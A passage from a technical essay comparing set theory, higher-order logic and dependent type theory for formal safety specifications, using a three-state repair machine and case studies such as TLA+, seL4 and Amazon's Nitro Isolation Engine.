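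The second concession is that machine proofs tend to need less human guidance in a typed system. Suppose the goal is (x + 1) + y = y + (x + 1). In a typed system the commutative law applies directly, because the type checker has already established that x + 1 is a real number. In set theory the law is "for all r, s ∈ ℝ, r + s = s + r", so applying it requires a proof that x + 1 ∈ ℝ. Both proofs contain the same steps, but the type checker does this one automatically.

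AI-written proofs weaken the first concession and strengthen the second. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, fewer specifications will go unverified. But when a language model fails to prove a badly formed claim, it may not identify the error, which a type checker would have located in seconds.

### TLA+: systems as formulas

TLA+ combines set theory with a logic of time. A state assigns a value to every variable, and a step is a pair of states, with a prime marking the values in the later one. If we leave out the probabilities, the machine becomes:

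```
Init   ≜ state = "W"
Run    ≜ state = "W" ∧ state′ ∈ {"W", "D"}
Repair ≜ state = "D" ∧ state′ ∈ {"W", "H"}
Spec   ≜ Init ∧ □[Run ∨ Repair]_state
```

The box means "always". In the last line, the machine starts in W, and every step is a run, a repair or a step that leaves `state` unchanged, which allows for pausing. A property is also a formula, and the claim that the system has the property is an implication, such as Spec ⇒ □(state ∈ {"W", "D", "H"}). This would be a declaration in a typed language, but in TLA+ it is a theorem that somebody has to prove.

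The bound of 0.004 is harder to express, because a TLA+ formula is true or false of a single run, whereas a probability concerns all the runs together. One could make the distribution the state, so that each step updates the probabilities of W, D and H, and then claim that the probability of H is at most 0.004 after three steps. That requires proofs about real numbers, for which the TLA+ tools long had little support. In reply to a 2014 question, Leslie Lamport wrote that no industrial user had asked for such proofs. Ten years later, Gunasekera, Sogokon and colleagues added support for formulas that involve only polynomials. That would be enough here, because the chance of harm is the polynomial pq(2 − p).

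Companies have mostly used TLA+ to find design errors in concurrent systems. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* collects reports from companies including Intel, Amazon, Microsoft, MongoDB and Oracle. Oracle has written hundreds of specifications for its cloud services. While working on the Xbox 360, Microsoft's Chuck Thacker and an intern found an error in the memory system that would have made the console's chips lock up after about four hours. IBM first told them that the error was impossible but later confirmed it.

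Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many Amazon engineers struggled with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Many teams there now use P, a language in which developers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages.

### Finite checks and proofs

Most of these users ran a model checker rather than a proof assistant. The model checker TLC explores every reachable state of a finite instance. Merz describes an allocator that shares resources among clients and must never let two clients hold the same resource at once. With three clients and two resources, TLC finds 400 distinct states and no error. A third resource raises the number of states to 8,000 and the running time from seconds to minutes. These runs don't show that the allocator is correct for four clients. Another tool, Apalache, searches with an SMT solver,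 an automatic prover that handles arithmetic, but it also explores only up to a bound.

The TLA+ Proof System, TLAPS, can prove a theorem for systems of every size at once. The user breaks the theorem into a hierarchy of smaller claims until automatic provers can deal with each one. The proof usually depends on an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from etcd, a widely used database whose servers elect a leader by majority vote. The goal is to prove that no two servers lead in the same term. That property alone doesn't include enough information about votes for a proof by induction, so the invariant adds that every leader has votes from a majority and that each server votes at most once per term. Any two majorities share a voter, so two leaders in one term must be the same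 server.

The same paper shows that finite checks can miss errors. An AI agent found that MongoDB's specification allowed one transaction to read through two routers with different timestamps, which violated a guarantee. The model checker had missed this because its configuration had only one router. In all, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the specifications they collected.

They then asked OpenAI models to prove 70 properties of 12 specifications. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31, including all 15 for one protocol that keeps processor caches consistent. It proved none of the 18 for ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates servers, though GPT-6 Astra proved two by finding a simpler invariant. In most failed attempts, the models never found a strong enough invariant or never connected their lemmas to the goal, and they would have had to do both in a typed language too.

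AI systems are also beginning to write the specifications. *Specula* (2026) presents a tool that generates TLA+ models from a system's source code and compares them with recorded runs of that system. *TraceFix* (2026) applies TLA+ to AI agents, using counterexamples to repair their coordination protocols.

### Side conditions and accepted nonsense

The most persistent drawback of set theory is having to prove membership conditions. *Verifying Safety Properties With the TLA+ Proof System*, a 2010 paper on TLAPS, reports that many theorems in its library have extra hypotheses that express "typing conditions". In the three-state machine, a prover must show that each M[s][C[s]][t] is a real number before it can rearrange the sum in Harm. This requires C[s] ∈ Avail[s], which requires C ∈ Policy and s ∈ State. The prover must also show, by induction on n, that each Harm(M, C)[n − 1][t] is a real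 number. Each condition is trivial, but together they can outnumber the interesting steps.

The language also accepts nonsensical expressions such as 2 ∩ ℕ, the intersection of a number with a set of numbers. With the usual encoding, 2 is the set {0, 1}, so 2 ∩ ℕ equals 2, and 3 ∈ 4 is a theorem. The mathematician de Bruijn found it ridiculous that a rational number and a set of points in the plane might have a non-empty intersection because of how someone encoded them. Lamport and Paulson reply that the encoding does no harm if one reasons about numbers only from their standard axioms, since 3 ∈ 4 doesn't follow from those. They add that, to people used to set theory, banning 2 ∩ ℕ is like changing English grammar so that "Rocks are carnivores" is no longer a sentence.

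This addresses the concern about false theorems but not the one about mistakes. If an author swaps two arguments and writes Harm(C, M), a type checker rejects it immediately. In set theory, the expression has some unknown value, and the team may discover the mistake only after a long attempt to prove the claim.

### Types on top of sets

Lamport and Paulson suggest a compromise in which types are optional annotations on an untyped specification. A tool would check them, and the author could ignore its warnings. TLA+ has moved in this direction. Informal Systems, which develops TLA+ tools, explains that the lack of types suits TLC, which only computes values, but makes things harder for tools that rely on SMT solvers. Apalache and TLAPS therefore both inferred types internally, and the company added Snowcat, a type checker that people can use directly. Kukovec (2025), in *SMT driven techniques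 for verifying distributed systems*, designs a type system for TLA+ and considers types helpful to designers as well as necessary for SMT solvers.

Mizar has worked this way for decades. Wiedijk's *Mizar's Soft Type System* explains its types as hidden predicates that the system keeps track of. For example, "for n being Nat holds…" means "for every set n, if n is a natural number, then…". The types are called soft because the underlying theory remains untyped. They can depend on values, as in "list of n", which becomes a predicate with two arguments. For the machine, an author could declare a type "Action of s" of actions available in state s. Mizar requires every type to have at least one member, so the author would have to prove that every state has an available action, which is true because the machine can always pause.

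Users can also add facts to the type checker if they prove them first. For example, once a user has proved that n − 1 ≥ 0 whenever n > 0 and registered this fact, the checker applies it automatically. Wiedijk proves that every type judgement derivable from a slightly simplified version of Mizar's rules corresponds to a provable statement in plain logic. He leaves open whether type checking under these rules always terminates. Mizar lets users declare that every element of n is also an element of n + 1, and under Wiedijk's rules a single expression could then have infinitely many types. In a 2015 mailing-list post titled *Mizar's type system*, Wiedijk agreed that predicates could in principle replace the types, but said that in practice the types make "a world of a difference".

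Mizar's type checker is part of the code that users must trust. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their 2026 work on dependent types. They use Lisa, a proof assistant with a small proof kernel based on first-order logic and set theory. Their central definition, in slightly simplified notation, is:

```
Pi(A, B) ≜ {f : f is a function with domain A
                and ∀x ∈ A. f[x] ∈ B(x)}
```

The full version selects f from a set that already exists, as restricted comprehension requires. If A is State and B(s) is Avail[s], then Pi(A, B) is the set Policy. One of their theorems states that if f ∈ Pi(A, B) and a ∈ A, then f[a] ∈ B(a). So C[s] ∈ Avail[s] follows from C ∈ Policy and s ∈ State. The type checker can derive such conditions automatically. It also constructs a proof of each one from the axioms, and Lisa's proof kernel checks that proof.

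This approach treats types as sets and uses ordinary equality between them, so it also avoids a difficulty Lean has with types such as Vec α (n + 0) and Vec α (0 + n). Once we prove that n + 0 = 0 + n, the two types are the same set, so any member of one is a member of the other.

Types that contain other types need more than ZFC. A function that works for every type in some collection needs a set, called a universe, that contains them all and is closed under Pi. Yang and colleagues obtain universes from Tarski's axiom, which places every set inside one and which Mizar's library also assumes. Users have to write the universe levels by hand. (The opposite construction, sets defined inside Lean, is the subject of *ZFLean* (2026).)

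Subtyping is only partial. In set theory, a function that accepts any integer has domain ℤ, so it does not belong to ℕ → ℕ even if all its values are natural numbers. The type checker can therefore relax the type of a function's result but not the type of its argument. Yang and colleagues also leave out inductive types, such as lists built one element at a time, and recursive definitions, which Lisa so far supports only for simple types. In the three-state machine, Harm is defined by recursion on the number of steps, so the specification's author would still have to prove by hand that Harm's values are real numbers.

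## Simple type theory and higher-order logic

Mizar and Snowcat add a type check on top of set theory. Simple type theory makes that check part of the logic, so most side conditions about membership in ℝ or ℕ disappear. But its types cannot depend on values, and experienced HOL users have developed several ways around that restriction.

### The rules of the system

*Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (Paulson, 2018) describes the version of simple type theory that HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL use. It starts from atomic types such as `bool`, the truth values, and `nat`, the natural numbers. Any two types σ and τ give a function type σ ⇒ τ, and the theory also has compound types such as `τ list`. Type variables, such as 'a and 'b in Isabelle, stand for arbitrary types.

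Terms consist of variables, constants, applications of a function to an argument, and expressions of the form λx. t, meaning the function that takes x to t. Two rules determine their types:

```
if f : σ ⇒ τ and a : σ, then f a : τ
if x : σ and t : τ,     then (λx. t) : σ ⇒ τ
```

A formula is a term of type `bool`. A set of elements of type σ is in effect a function from σ to `bool` that returns true for the members, so x ∈ S means S x. Russell's paradox cannot arise, because x ∈ x would require x to have both the type σ and the type σ ⇒ bool. Variables can also range over functions and predicates, which is why the logic is called higher-order. A formula in HOL can therefore quantify over a model as a function, whereas first-order set theory has to represent the model as a set first.

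Type variables let one definition of union work for both sets of numbers and sets of controllers. A theorem that contains the type variable 'a holds for any type that replaces it. But the logic has no quantifier over types, so "for every type 'a" cannot appear inside a formula, for example as a hypothesis.

Equality has type 'a ⇒ 'a ⇒ bool, so both sides of an equation must have the same type. The other logical symbols can be defined using equality. For instance, ∀x. P x can mean that P equals the function λx. True. Agerholm, in *A Comparison of HOL-ST and Isabelle/ZF*, counts eight primitive inference rules in the HOL system. One replaces equals with equals, another evaluates (λx. t) a by substituting a for x in t, and another substitutes types for type variables.

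The choice operator, written εx. P x, works like `choose` in set theory, except that its value always has the right type, even if nothing satisfies P. Every type must therefore have at least one member.

A user creates a new type by picking an existing type, giving a predicate on it and proving that at least one value satisfies the predicate. The members of the new type correspond one to one to the values that satisfy it. For example, probability distributions over the machine's three states are functions from states to real numbers with no negative values and a total of 1. The function that gives W probability 1 meets these conditions, so the type can be defined.

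The predicate may contain type variables but not variables for values. So one can define the type of real numbers between 0.01 and 0.02, but not the type of those between l and u, where l and u are variables.

Developers derive lists, recursive functions and inductive definitions from the basic logic, which takes more than 10,000 lines of machine proof even in HOL Light. Paulson points out that dependent type theories generally add such features to the calculus itself. Deriving them is more work, but developers only have to do it once, and a mistake in the derivation cannot make a false theorem provable.

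### The three-state machine with type variables

A general decision process needs a type variable 's for states, which we take to be finite here, and another, 'a, for actions. The available actions are a set that depends on the state:

```
avail :: 's ⇒ 'a set
step  :: 's ⇒ 'a ⇒ 's ⇒ real

model avail step  ≡  ∀s. avail s ≠ {} ∧ (∀a ∈ avail s.
                         (∀t. step s a t ≥ 0) ∧ (∑t. step s a t) = 1)
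policy avail π    ≡  ∀s. π s ∈ avail s

harm step π Bad 0 s       = (if s ∈ Bad then 1 else 0)
harm step π Bad (n + 1) s = (if s ∈ Bad then 1
                             else ∑t. step s (π s) t * harm step π Bad n t)
```

For our machine, 's becomes a type with the members W, D and H, and 'a a type with the members run, repair and pause. T p q is the transition function from the earlier table, and C is again the run-and-repair controller:

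```
∀p q. 0.01 ≤ p ∧ p ≤ 0.02 ∧ 0.05 ≤ q ∧ q ≤ 0.10 ⟶
      harm (T p q) C {H} 3 W ≤ 0.004
```

The author doesn't need to add that p and q are real numbers, because the type of T implies it. Nobody has to prove by induction that `harm` returns real numbers, and swapped arguments fail the type check.

The specification must also require `policy avail π`. Since `avail s` is a set and not a type, the type checker cannot tell whether a controller picks only available actions. The function `step` accepts every pair of a state and an action, so `T p q W repair` has a value even though "repair" is not available in W. Suppose the author sets all the probabilities there to zero and claims that some controller that never pauses in W or D keeps the chance of harm over the same three steps below 0.001 for the whole class. This claim is false, because run-and-repair is the only legal controller of that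 kind and its worst-case chance of harm is 0.00396. But if the author omits `policy avail π`, the claim can be proved, because a controller that picks "repair" in W has no chance of reaching any state, including H.

For this one machine, `avail` is a constant, so the author could prevent the mistake by defining a type of legal controllers. No such type exists for an arbitrary `avail`.

### Substitutes for dependent types

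Vectors were an early difficulty. A dot product makes sense only for two vectors of the same length, so the length ought to be part of the type, but the length is a number, and simple types cannot depend on numbers. Early versions of HOL had separate types for 4-bit words, 8-bit words and so on. John Harrison, who developed HOL Light, improved on this in 2005 by representing the length n as a type with n members. A vector of real numbers is then a function from that type to `real`. A type variable can stand for the length, so one theorem covers all lengths, and the type checker rejects the dot product of a 3-vector and a 4-vector.

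Paulson calls the idea ingenious, but his slides, also titled *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (Paulson, 2019), list its limitations. There are no vectors of length 0, because every type has at least one member. To apply the library's theorems about ℝⁿ to real numbers, one must write ℝ¹ instead of ℝ. Because the length is a type, one cannot prove a theorem by induction on it. An engineer with a row of n water tanks could state a bound for every n in this style, but could not prove it by adding one tank at a time.

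Isabelle's type classes remove some of these problems. A type class consists of operations and laws, and a user adds a type to the class by defining the operations for it and proving the laws. For example, the natural numbers, integers, rationals, reals and complex numbers all belong to a class with the axiom x + 0 = x, so the law doesn't need a separate version for each type. The class of Euclidean spaces includes ℝ itself, which makes the detour through ℝ¹ unnecessary, but induction on the dimension is still impossible.

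The class of topological spaces shows the limits of type classes. Its one operation, `open`, determines which sets of elements are open, and its laws concern the whole type, intersections and unions. The type alone determines the meaning of `open`, so each type has only one topology. A user who wants a different topology on the real numbers has to define a copy of them as a new type. The space must also be the whole type, but many spaces are not types in Isabelle. Paulson (2021) writes in *ALEXANDRIA* that a lot of the library's generality was "illusory", and he found it discouraging that so many proofs would have to be redone in a more general setting.

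Safety models can run into the same restriction. The events an operator can distinguish at noon and those they can distinguish by evening are two collections over the same type of outcomes, but a type class could provide only one of them.

The alternative is to give each structure a carrier set, an explicit set that marks which elements of the type belong to it. Isabelle users usually combine carrier sets with locales. A locale is a named context with parameters and assumptions, such as:

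```
locale decision_process =
  fixes S     :: 's set
    and avail :: 's ⇒ 'a set
    and step  :: 's ⇒ 'a ⇒ 's ⇒ real
  assumes finite S
    and ∀s ∈ S. avail s ≠ {}
    and ∀s ∈ S. ∀a ∈ avail s.
          (∀t ∈ S. step s a t ≥ 0) ∧ (∑t ∈ S. step s a t) = 1
```

Anything proved inside the locale applies to every S, `avail` and `step` that satisfy the assumptions. The carrier set S can depend on a value. For example, S could be {0, …, N}, the possible levels of a tank in whole litres, and induction on N is possible again. Locales can also extend and combine other locales. *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple* (Bordg, Paulson and Li, 2021) explains that a locale is logically just a predicate, and that its power comes from the way Isabelle manages hierarchies of locales.

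Carrier sets bring back the membership conditions of set theory, although a good locale can hide some of them. For example, the topology locale of Bordg and colleagues assumes that every open set is a subset of the carrier, which removes the need for dozens of trivial hypotheses elsewhere. Statements also become long because they must list the components of each structure, so "𝔞 is an ideal of the ring R" becomes `ideal 𝔞 R (+) (·) 0 1`. An older Isabelle algebra library avoided this by packing the components into a single record, but a record cannot inherit from two others at once, so even the library's definition of an abelian group required the structure of a ring.

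Even with locales, a set in HOL has elements of a single type, and the type of a model includes the type of its states. A model class can therefore vary p, q or the carrier set S, but it cannot contain both a model with states W, D and H and a model whose states are real numbers unless the author first combines the two kinds of state into a common type.

### Whether simple types are too weak

The clearest case against HOL comes from domain theory, which gives mathematical meanings to programs. Because programs can take other programs as input, domain theory needs a space D with the same structure as the space of continuous functions from D to D. The standard construction starts from a small space D₀ and builds a sequence D₀, D₁, D₂, …, with each space embedded in the next. D is the inverse limit of this sequence, and its elements are infinite tuples (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) with each xₙ in Dₙ.

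If each space is the function space of the one before, the natural types are σ, σ ⇒ σ, (σ ⇒ σ) ⇒ (σ ⇒ σ), and so on. Tuples with one component from each space have no simple type. Agerholm reports that HOL cannot define the construction directly, and that an indirect definition would first need a universal type with dependent products, which would probably be difficult to derive.

Geometry raises a similar problem. An n-dimensional manifold is a space that looks like ℝⁿ close up, but Harrison's encoding does not provide a type ℝⁿ for a natural number n. In *Why dependent type theory?*, Morrison (2020) quotes the developers of an Isabelle/HOL manifolds library, who avoided this type because simple type theory cannot define it.

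The best-known challenge came from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who uses Lean. "What can Isabelle/HOL actually do before it breaks? Nobody knows," he wrote in a February 2020 blog post. He asked whether the system could handle schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, and conjectured that whole areas of mathematics were beyond its capabilities. He also asked for the Picard group of a scheme, though Morrison noted at the time that, as far as he knew, no proof assistant had it.

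Schemes raise the same difficulty as `avail`. Part of a scheme is a sheaf, which assigns a ring 𝔉(U) to each open set U of a space. In Lean the type of 𝔉(U) can depend on U. Simple type theory doesn't allow this, so Bordg and colleagues gave 𝔉 the type `'a set ⇒ 'b set`, which makes all the rings subsets of one type 'b, and had addition and multiplication take U as an extra argument. In 7,300 lines, they defined schemes and proved that every affine scheme is a scheme, the benchmark Buzzard's group had reached in Lean. This answers the question about schemes, although the Picard group also needs tensor products of sheaves of modules.

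Field extensions had worried Paulson too. F[a] is the field F extended with a root a of some polynomial, just as the complex numbers are ℝ extended with a square root of −1. Proving that every field has an algebraically closed extension requires extending the field infinitely many times. This would be hopeless if each extension needed a new type, but with carrier sets all the fields can be subsets of one large type. Paulo Emílio de Vilhena and Martin Baillon were the first to prove the theorem in any proof assistant, using Isabelle/HOL.

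Their proof was an early result of ALEXANDRIA, a project Paulson led with funding from the European Research Council. He expected the project to reach mathematics that HOL could not easily handle, but in November 2025 he wrote, "We never hit any wall." He adds that people then stopped saying that mathematics needs dependent types and began saying that dependent types give nicer proofs, a claim he thinks they have never established. Paulson created Isabelle, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but anyone can check the proofs by running them.

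These results refute the strong claim that simple types cannot express advanced mathematics. The workarounds still require a person to write and prove conditions that a dependent type would have encoded, both in Bordg and colleagues' development and in the three-state machine. Paulson replies that dependent types have not helped much in analysis, where Coquelicot, a leading Coq library, avoids them in its definitions of integrals and derivatives because they had made the standard definitions cumbersome.

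### Adding ZFC to HOL

A user who needs more can add set theory to HOL. In HOL-ST, the system Agerholm used for the inverse limit, Mike Gordon declared a new type V of sets and a membership relation of type V ⇒ V ⇒ bool, then postulated eight axioms about them. HOL's choice operator makes a separate axiom of choice unnecessary. Unlike an ordinary definition, the added axioms can make new theorems about old concepts provable, and users must trust that the axioms are consistent.

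The combination keeps some benefits of types. Agerholm could represent an increasing sequence of elements in a space as an ordinary HOL function from natural numbers to V, and the type checker checked that every index was a number. In Isabelle/ZF, which is purely set-theoretic, this required a proof. Even so, proofs in Isabelle/ZF were considerably shorter and easier to write, because its tools for set theory were better.

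HOL is much weaker than ZFC, but ALEXANDRIA rarely needed the extra axioms. Paulson can recall only a couple of proofs that required them, and those theorems mentioned ZF sets in their statements. Even elaborate definitions such as schemes don't go very far up the hierarchy of sets. The same should be true of most world models, since real numbers, functions of them and probability measures on them are only a few steps above the natural numbers. For safety specifications, the lack of types that depend on values is likely to matter much more than the weakness of the axioms.

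### The seL4 microkernel

HOL has long been used to verify real systems. The most famous example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Klein (2009) presents the original Isabelle/HOL proof, which connects three descriptions of the system.

The top level is an abstract specification of 4,900 lines, which describes what each operation does but not how. It mostly uses sets, lists, trees, functions and records, along with 32-bit words. Where several results would be correct, it allows all of them. For example, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run, or none. The next level down is an executable specification that fixes such choices, and the level below that is the C code, whose meaning the team also defined in Isabelle/HOL.

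The main theorem is that the C code refines the abstract specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the code does. To prove it, the team defined a relation R between concrete and abstract states. They showed that whenever R holds and the concrete system takes a step, the abstract system can take a matching step after which R still holds. Programs running on seL4 may make any change to the memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested treating people in a world model the same way.

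The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and libraries. The abstract specification took only about four person-months, but the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in it and 200 in the executable specification. About half of these changes related to bugs. Student projects and work on an x86 version had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification started in earnest, and the verification then found another 144.

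Later changes could also take a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke invariants that much of the proof depended on.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. The other 1,200 start the system up. seL4's current list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, includes the correctness of this code, about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors, cache management, and the hardware. The proofs also assume that devices that can write directly to memory are absent or work correctly. A later proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing, so a program might still extract information from how long an operation takes. The original proof also assumed that the C compiler was correct, but on some processors an automatic tool now checks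 the compiled code.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Small defects have turned up in every kind of unverified code, including the startup code, and in the assumptions about hardware. This is about as good as evidence for formal verification gets, and it suggests that the remaining risk lies in the unverified code and the assumptions.

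### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon's cloud runs different customers' virtual machines on the same physical server. On servers with its Graviton5 processor, a small Rust program called the Nitro Isolation Engine isolates these machines from each other. Mulligan (2025) announced in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that Amazon had verified the program in Isabelle/HOL with around 260,000 lines of models and proofs. By 2026 the development had grown to about 330,000 lines, according to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who include Mulligan and Paulson, and Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*.

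Each operation has a contract that describes the state before and after it. For example, a request to turn on a virtual processor that is already on must return the error code AlreadyOn and change nothing else. The proofs establish that each verified operation finishes, meets its contract and makes no memory errors.

Confidentiality needs a different kind of statement. Write s ≈ t if an observer cannot tell the states s and t apart. The requirement, leaving aside information that the system may deliberately release, is:

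```
∀s t. s ≈ t ⟶ next s ≈ next t
```

Suppose each machine has a public and a private register, and the observer sees only the public one. A program that sets the public register to 1 when the private register is 1, and otherwise leaves the public register unchanged, violates the requirement. Two machines that looked the same before the step may look different after it, and the observer can then deduce the private value. A TLA+ formula describes one run at a time, so in TLA+ one would model two copies of the machine together. In HOL, `next` is an ordinary function, so the statement can compare two states directly.

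The April 2026 Amazon Science article *Isabelle/HOL* says the proof assistant was chosen for its balance of expressiveness, automation, readability and ability to cope with large proofs. Type classes let the plus sign work for machine words as well as numbers, and locales organised the specifications. Sledgehammer, which links Isabelle to external automatic provers, also helped. A laptop could check the quarter-million-line version in half an hour.

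According to the same article, specifications take up much of the development. A customer who wants to rely on the confidentiality theorem can skip the contracts for individual operations, because proofs connect these contracts to the theorem. The customer still has to read the definition of ≈, the model of the processor and the formal meaning of the Rust code. Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

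The verification includes the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, but Chong and colleagues list the management of PCI devices and virtual interrupts as future work. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon used two other tools, Verus and Iris, for the locks that coordinate several processor cores. Iris is built in Rocq, so the assurance case for this program already involves both simple and dependent types.

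## Dependent type theory

In the HOL version of the three-state machine, only the hypothesis `policy avail π` rules out a controller that "repairs" a working machine, and an author can forget to include that hypothesis. In dependent type theory, each state can have its own type of available actions, so the type checker rejects that controller. However, dependent types make equality more complicated, which causes much of the trouble that users report.

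### Types that depend on values

An inductive type is one that the user declares by listing every way to construct a member. In Lean, the machine's states form such a type, and its actions form a family of types, one for each state:

```
inductive State where
  | W | D | H

inductive Action : State → Type where
  | run    : Action .W
  | repair : Action .D
  | pause  : (s : State) → Action s
```

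`Action .W` contains run and pause, `Action .D` contains repair and pause, and `Action .H` contains only pause. The natural numbers are also an inductive type, whose members are zero and the successor of each member. A definition that handles these two cases is a recursion, and a proof that does so is an induction. Lean and Rocq build inductive types into their logic, and these types have caused bugs in the checkers.

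The type of a dependent function's result can vary with its argument. A function of type `(s : State) → Action s` takes a state and returns an action available in that state, which is exactly what a controller does. Here is the run-and-repair controller:

```
def C : (s : State) → Action s
  | .W => .run
  | .D => .repair
  | .H => .pause .H
```

If the author wrote `.repair` in the first case, Lean would report a type error, because `.repair` belongs to `Action .D`, not `Action .W`.

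Similarly, a member of the dependent pair type `(s : State) × Action s` consists of a state and an action available in it, which would suit an entry in the machine's log. Often the second component is a proof. For example, a member of the Lean subtype `{x : ℝ // 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1}` is a real number together with a proof that it lies between 0 and 1. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a file decompression program in which a function that reads n bytes returns an array with a proof that its length is n. When the program later takes the first byte of a block, Lean requires a proof that the block isn't empty, which the programmer derives from the known length.

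Every type itself has a type. If the type of all types belonged to itself, a contradiction similar to Russell's paradox would follow. Lean therefore has an infinite series of universes, in which `State` belongs to `Type`, `Type` belongs to `Type 1`, and so on. Miller counts these universes among the complications that simpler approaches to logic avoid.

### Propositions as types

The lowest universe, `Prop`, contains the propositions. Each proposition is a type, and its members are its proofs. *A Brief Survey of Type Theory* (Paulson, 2021) traces the idea to Arend Heyting's account of what a proof is. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs. A proof that something with a certain property exists is a pair of a value and a proof that the value has the property. A proof of a "for all x" statement is a function that turns each x into a proof of the statement for that x.

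The claim that the machine can always do something is a small example:

```
theorem can_act : ∀ s : State, Nonempty (Action s) :=
  fun s => ⟨.pause s⟩

def alwaysPause : (s : State) → Action s :=
  fun s => .pause s
```

The proof in the first definition is a function that produces the pause action for every state. The second definition, a controller that always pauses, is almost the same function.

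Proofs and data still need different treatment. Paulson considers a logarithm function that takes a number x paired with a proof that x > 0. The logarithm of 2 should not depend on which proof was supplied. Lean prevents this through proof irrelevance, a rule that makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal.

### What the checker rejects

The rest of the machine's specification, apart from a few minor declarations, is:

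```
def Dist  := {d : State → ℝ // (∀ t, 0 ≤ d t) ∧ ∑ t, d t = 1}
def Model := (s : State) → Action s → Dist

def harm (M : Model) (π : (s : State) → Action s) : Nat → State → ℝ
  | _,     .H => 1
  | 0,     _  => 0
  | n + 1, s  => ∑ t, (M s (π s)).val t * harm M π n t
```

Let `Prob` be the subtype of real numbers from 0 to 1, and let `T p q` be the model with wear probability p and repair risk q. The safety claim is:

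```
∀ p q : Prob, 0.01 ≤ p.val → p.val ≤ 0.02 →
              0.05 ≤ q.val → q.val ≤ 0.10 →
    harm (T p q) C 3 .W ≤ 0.004
```

The parameters belong to `Prob` because `T` has to return valid probability distributions. Whoever defines `T` must prove, for example, that 1 − p is not negative.

The three encodings treat four possible mistakes as follows:

| Mistake | Set theory | Simple type theory | Dependent type theory |
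|---|---|---|---|
| Model and controller swapped in `harm` | accepted | type error | type error |
| Controller repairs in W | accepted, but not in Policy | accepted, but violates `policy` | type error |
| Probabilities add up to 0.9 | accepted, but not in Dist | accepted, but violates `model` | required proof is impossible |
| Range of p entered as 0.001 to 0.002 | accepted | accepted | accepted |

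In the second and third rows, all three encodings contain the necessary condition, but in set theory and HOL the author has to remember to add it. In HOL, leaving out `policy avail π` made a false bound of 0.001 provable. In Lean, π ranges only over legal controllers, so no separate hypothesis is needed and that claim stays false.

The last row contains a mistake about the world, which no type checker can detect. Lean would also raise no error if the author had declared `repair` as an action for W.

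### Two notions of equality

Lean often has to check whether two types are the same, which it does mainly by simplifying both and comparing the results. Lean's programming textbook calls expressions that pass this test definitionally equal. For example, if `Vect α n` is the type of vectors with n elements of type α, then `Vect String (1 + 4)` and `Vect String (3 + 2)` are the same type because both lengths compute to 5. Rocq works similarly. Chlipala (2008) shows its simplification steps one at a time, such as applying a function to its argument or selecting the matching case.

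The trouble starts with variables. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number:

```
n + 0       = n
n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1
```

The first rule reduces n + 0 to n. But 0 + n is stuck, because neither rule applies until n is replaced by zero or a successor. The expressions n + m and m + n are stuck too, and they differ, so Lean does not automatically treat a vector of length n + m as one of length m + n.

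The two lengths are still propositionally equal, which means that `n + m = m + n` has a proof. The proof is an easy induction, but the type checker doesn't search for it, so the user has to cite it. If `v` has type `Vect α (n + m)`, then `Nat.add_comm n m ▸ v` has type `Vect α (m + n)`. Using a proof to change the type of an expression is called a cast.

A type theory can treat every provable equation as an equality of types, but then no algorithm can check types in all cases. According to Paulson's *Why not just use Lean?* (2026), researchers at first took this stronger equality for granted, and the consensus moved to the weaker, computable equality around 1990.

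The three-state machine can also need casts. Suppose an engineer has an action `a` of type `Action s` and a proof `h` that s = W. A function that expects an `Action .W` won't accept `a`, but it will accept the cast `h ▸ a`.

### How casts spread

In *Proofs and casts*, Elhage (2025) describes running into the problem while learning Lean. He wrote a function that joins a vector of length m to one of length n. The definition needed no cast when he declared the result's length as n + m, which matches the way Lean computes addition, but both cases of the definition needed one when he declared it as m + n.

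He then wanted to prove that the first element of the joined vector is the first element of the first vector. With the cast-free version, this took two short steps. With the other version, even the statement needed a cast, and the proof got stuck. Lean can find the first element only when the vector has the form of an element in front of a shorter vector. Here the vector was inside a cast, and a cast disappears only once both sides of its equation are the same.

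Other users got the proof to work with a lemma that merges two successive casts. Kyle Miller, an expert who replied, recommended a special cast function for vector lengths, with lemmas that move casts outwards until they cancel. Another user objected that every new type would need its own set of these lemmas.

Lean's textbook explains that addition can be defined by recursion on either number with the same results, but a function that joins vectors may pass the type check with one definition and fail with the other. Programmers can normally rewrite the inside of a function without affecting its users. Once a function appears in a type, however, its internal workings matter to everyone who uses that type. An otherwise harmless improvement to a library could therefore break a safety specification, although the checker would report an error rather than silently change the specification's meaning.

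Type checking can also be slow because it may have to run a lot of code. While writing a thesis on slow proof assistants, Jason Gross attributed a large class of their performance problems to the use or misuse of dependent types.

### When practitioners avoid dependent types

The textbook's summary calls frequent casts a "code smell", a sign of poor design. The general advice in Lean is to use subtypes and explicit propositions in most cases, so a vector would be an ordinary list with a separate proof of its length. Several people have told Paulson that using dependent types well means knowing when not to use them. He says that their use is discouraged in Lean's main library, Mathlib, and in Rocq's SSReflect and Mathematical Components.

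For the three-state machine, the advice leads to a single type `Act` with the members run, repair and pause, and a predicate `avail` for the actions available in each state. A controller then has this type:

```
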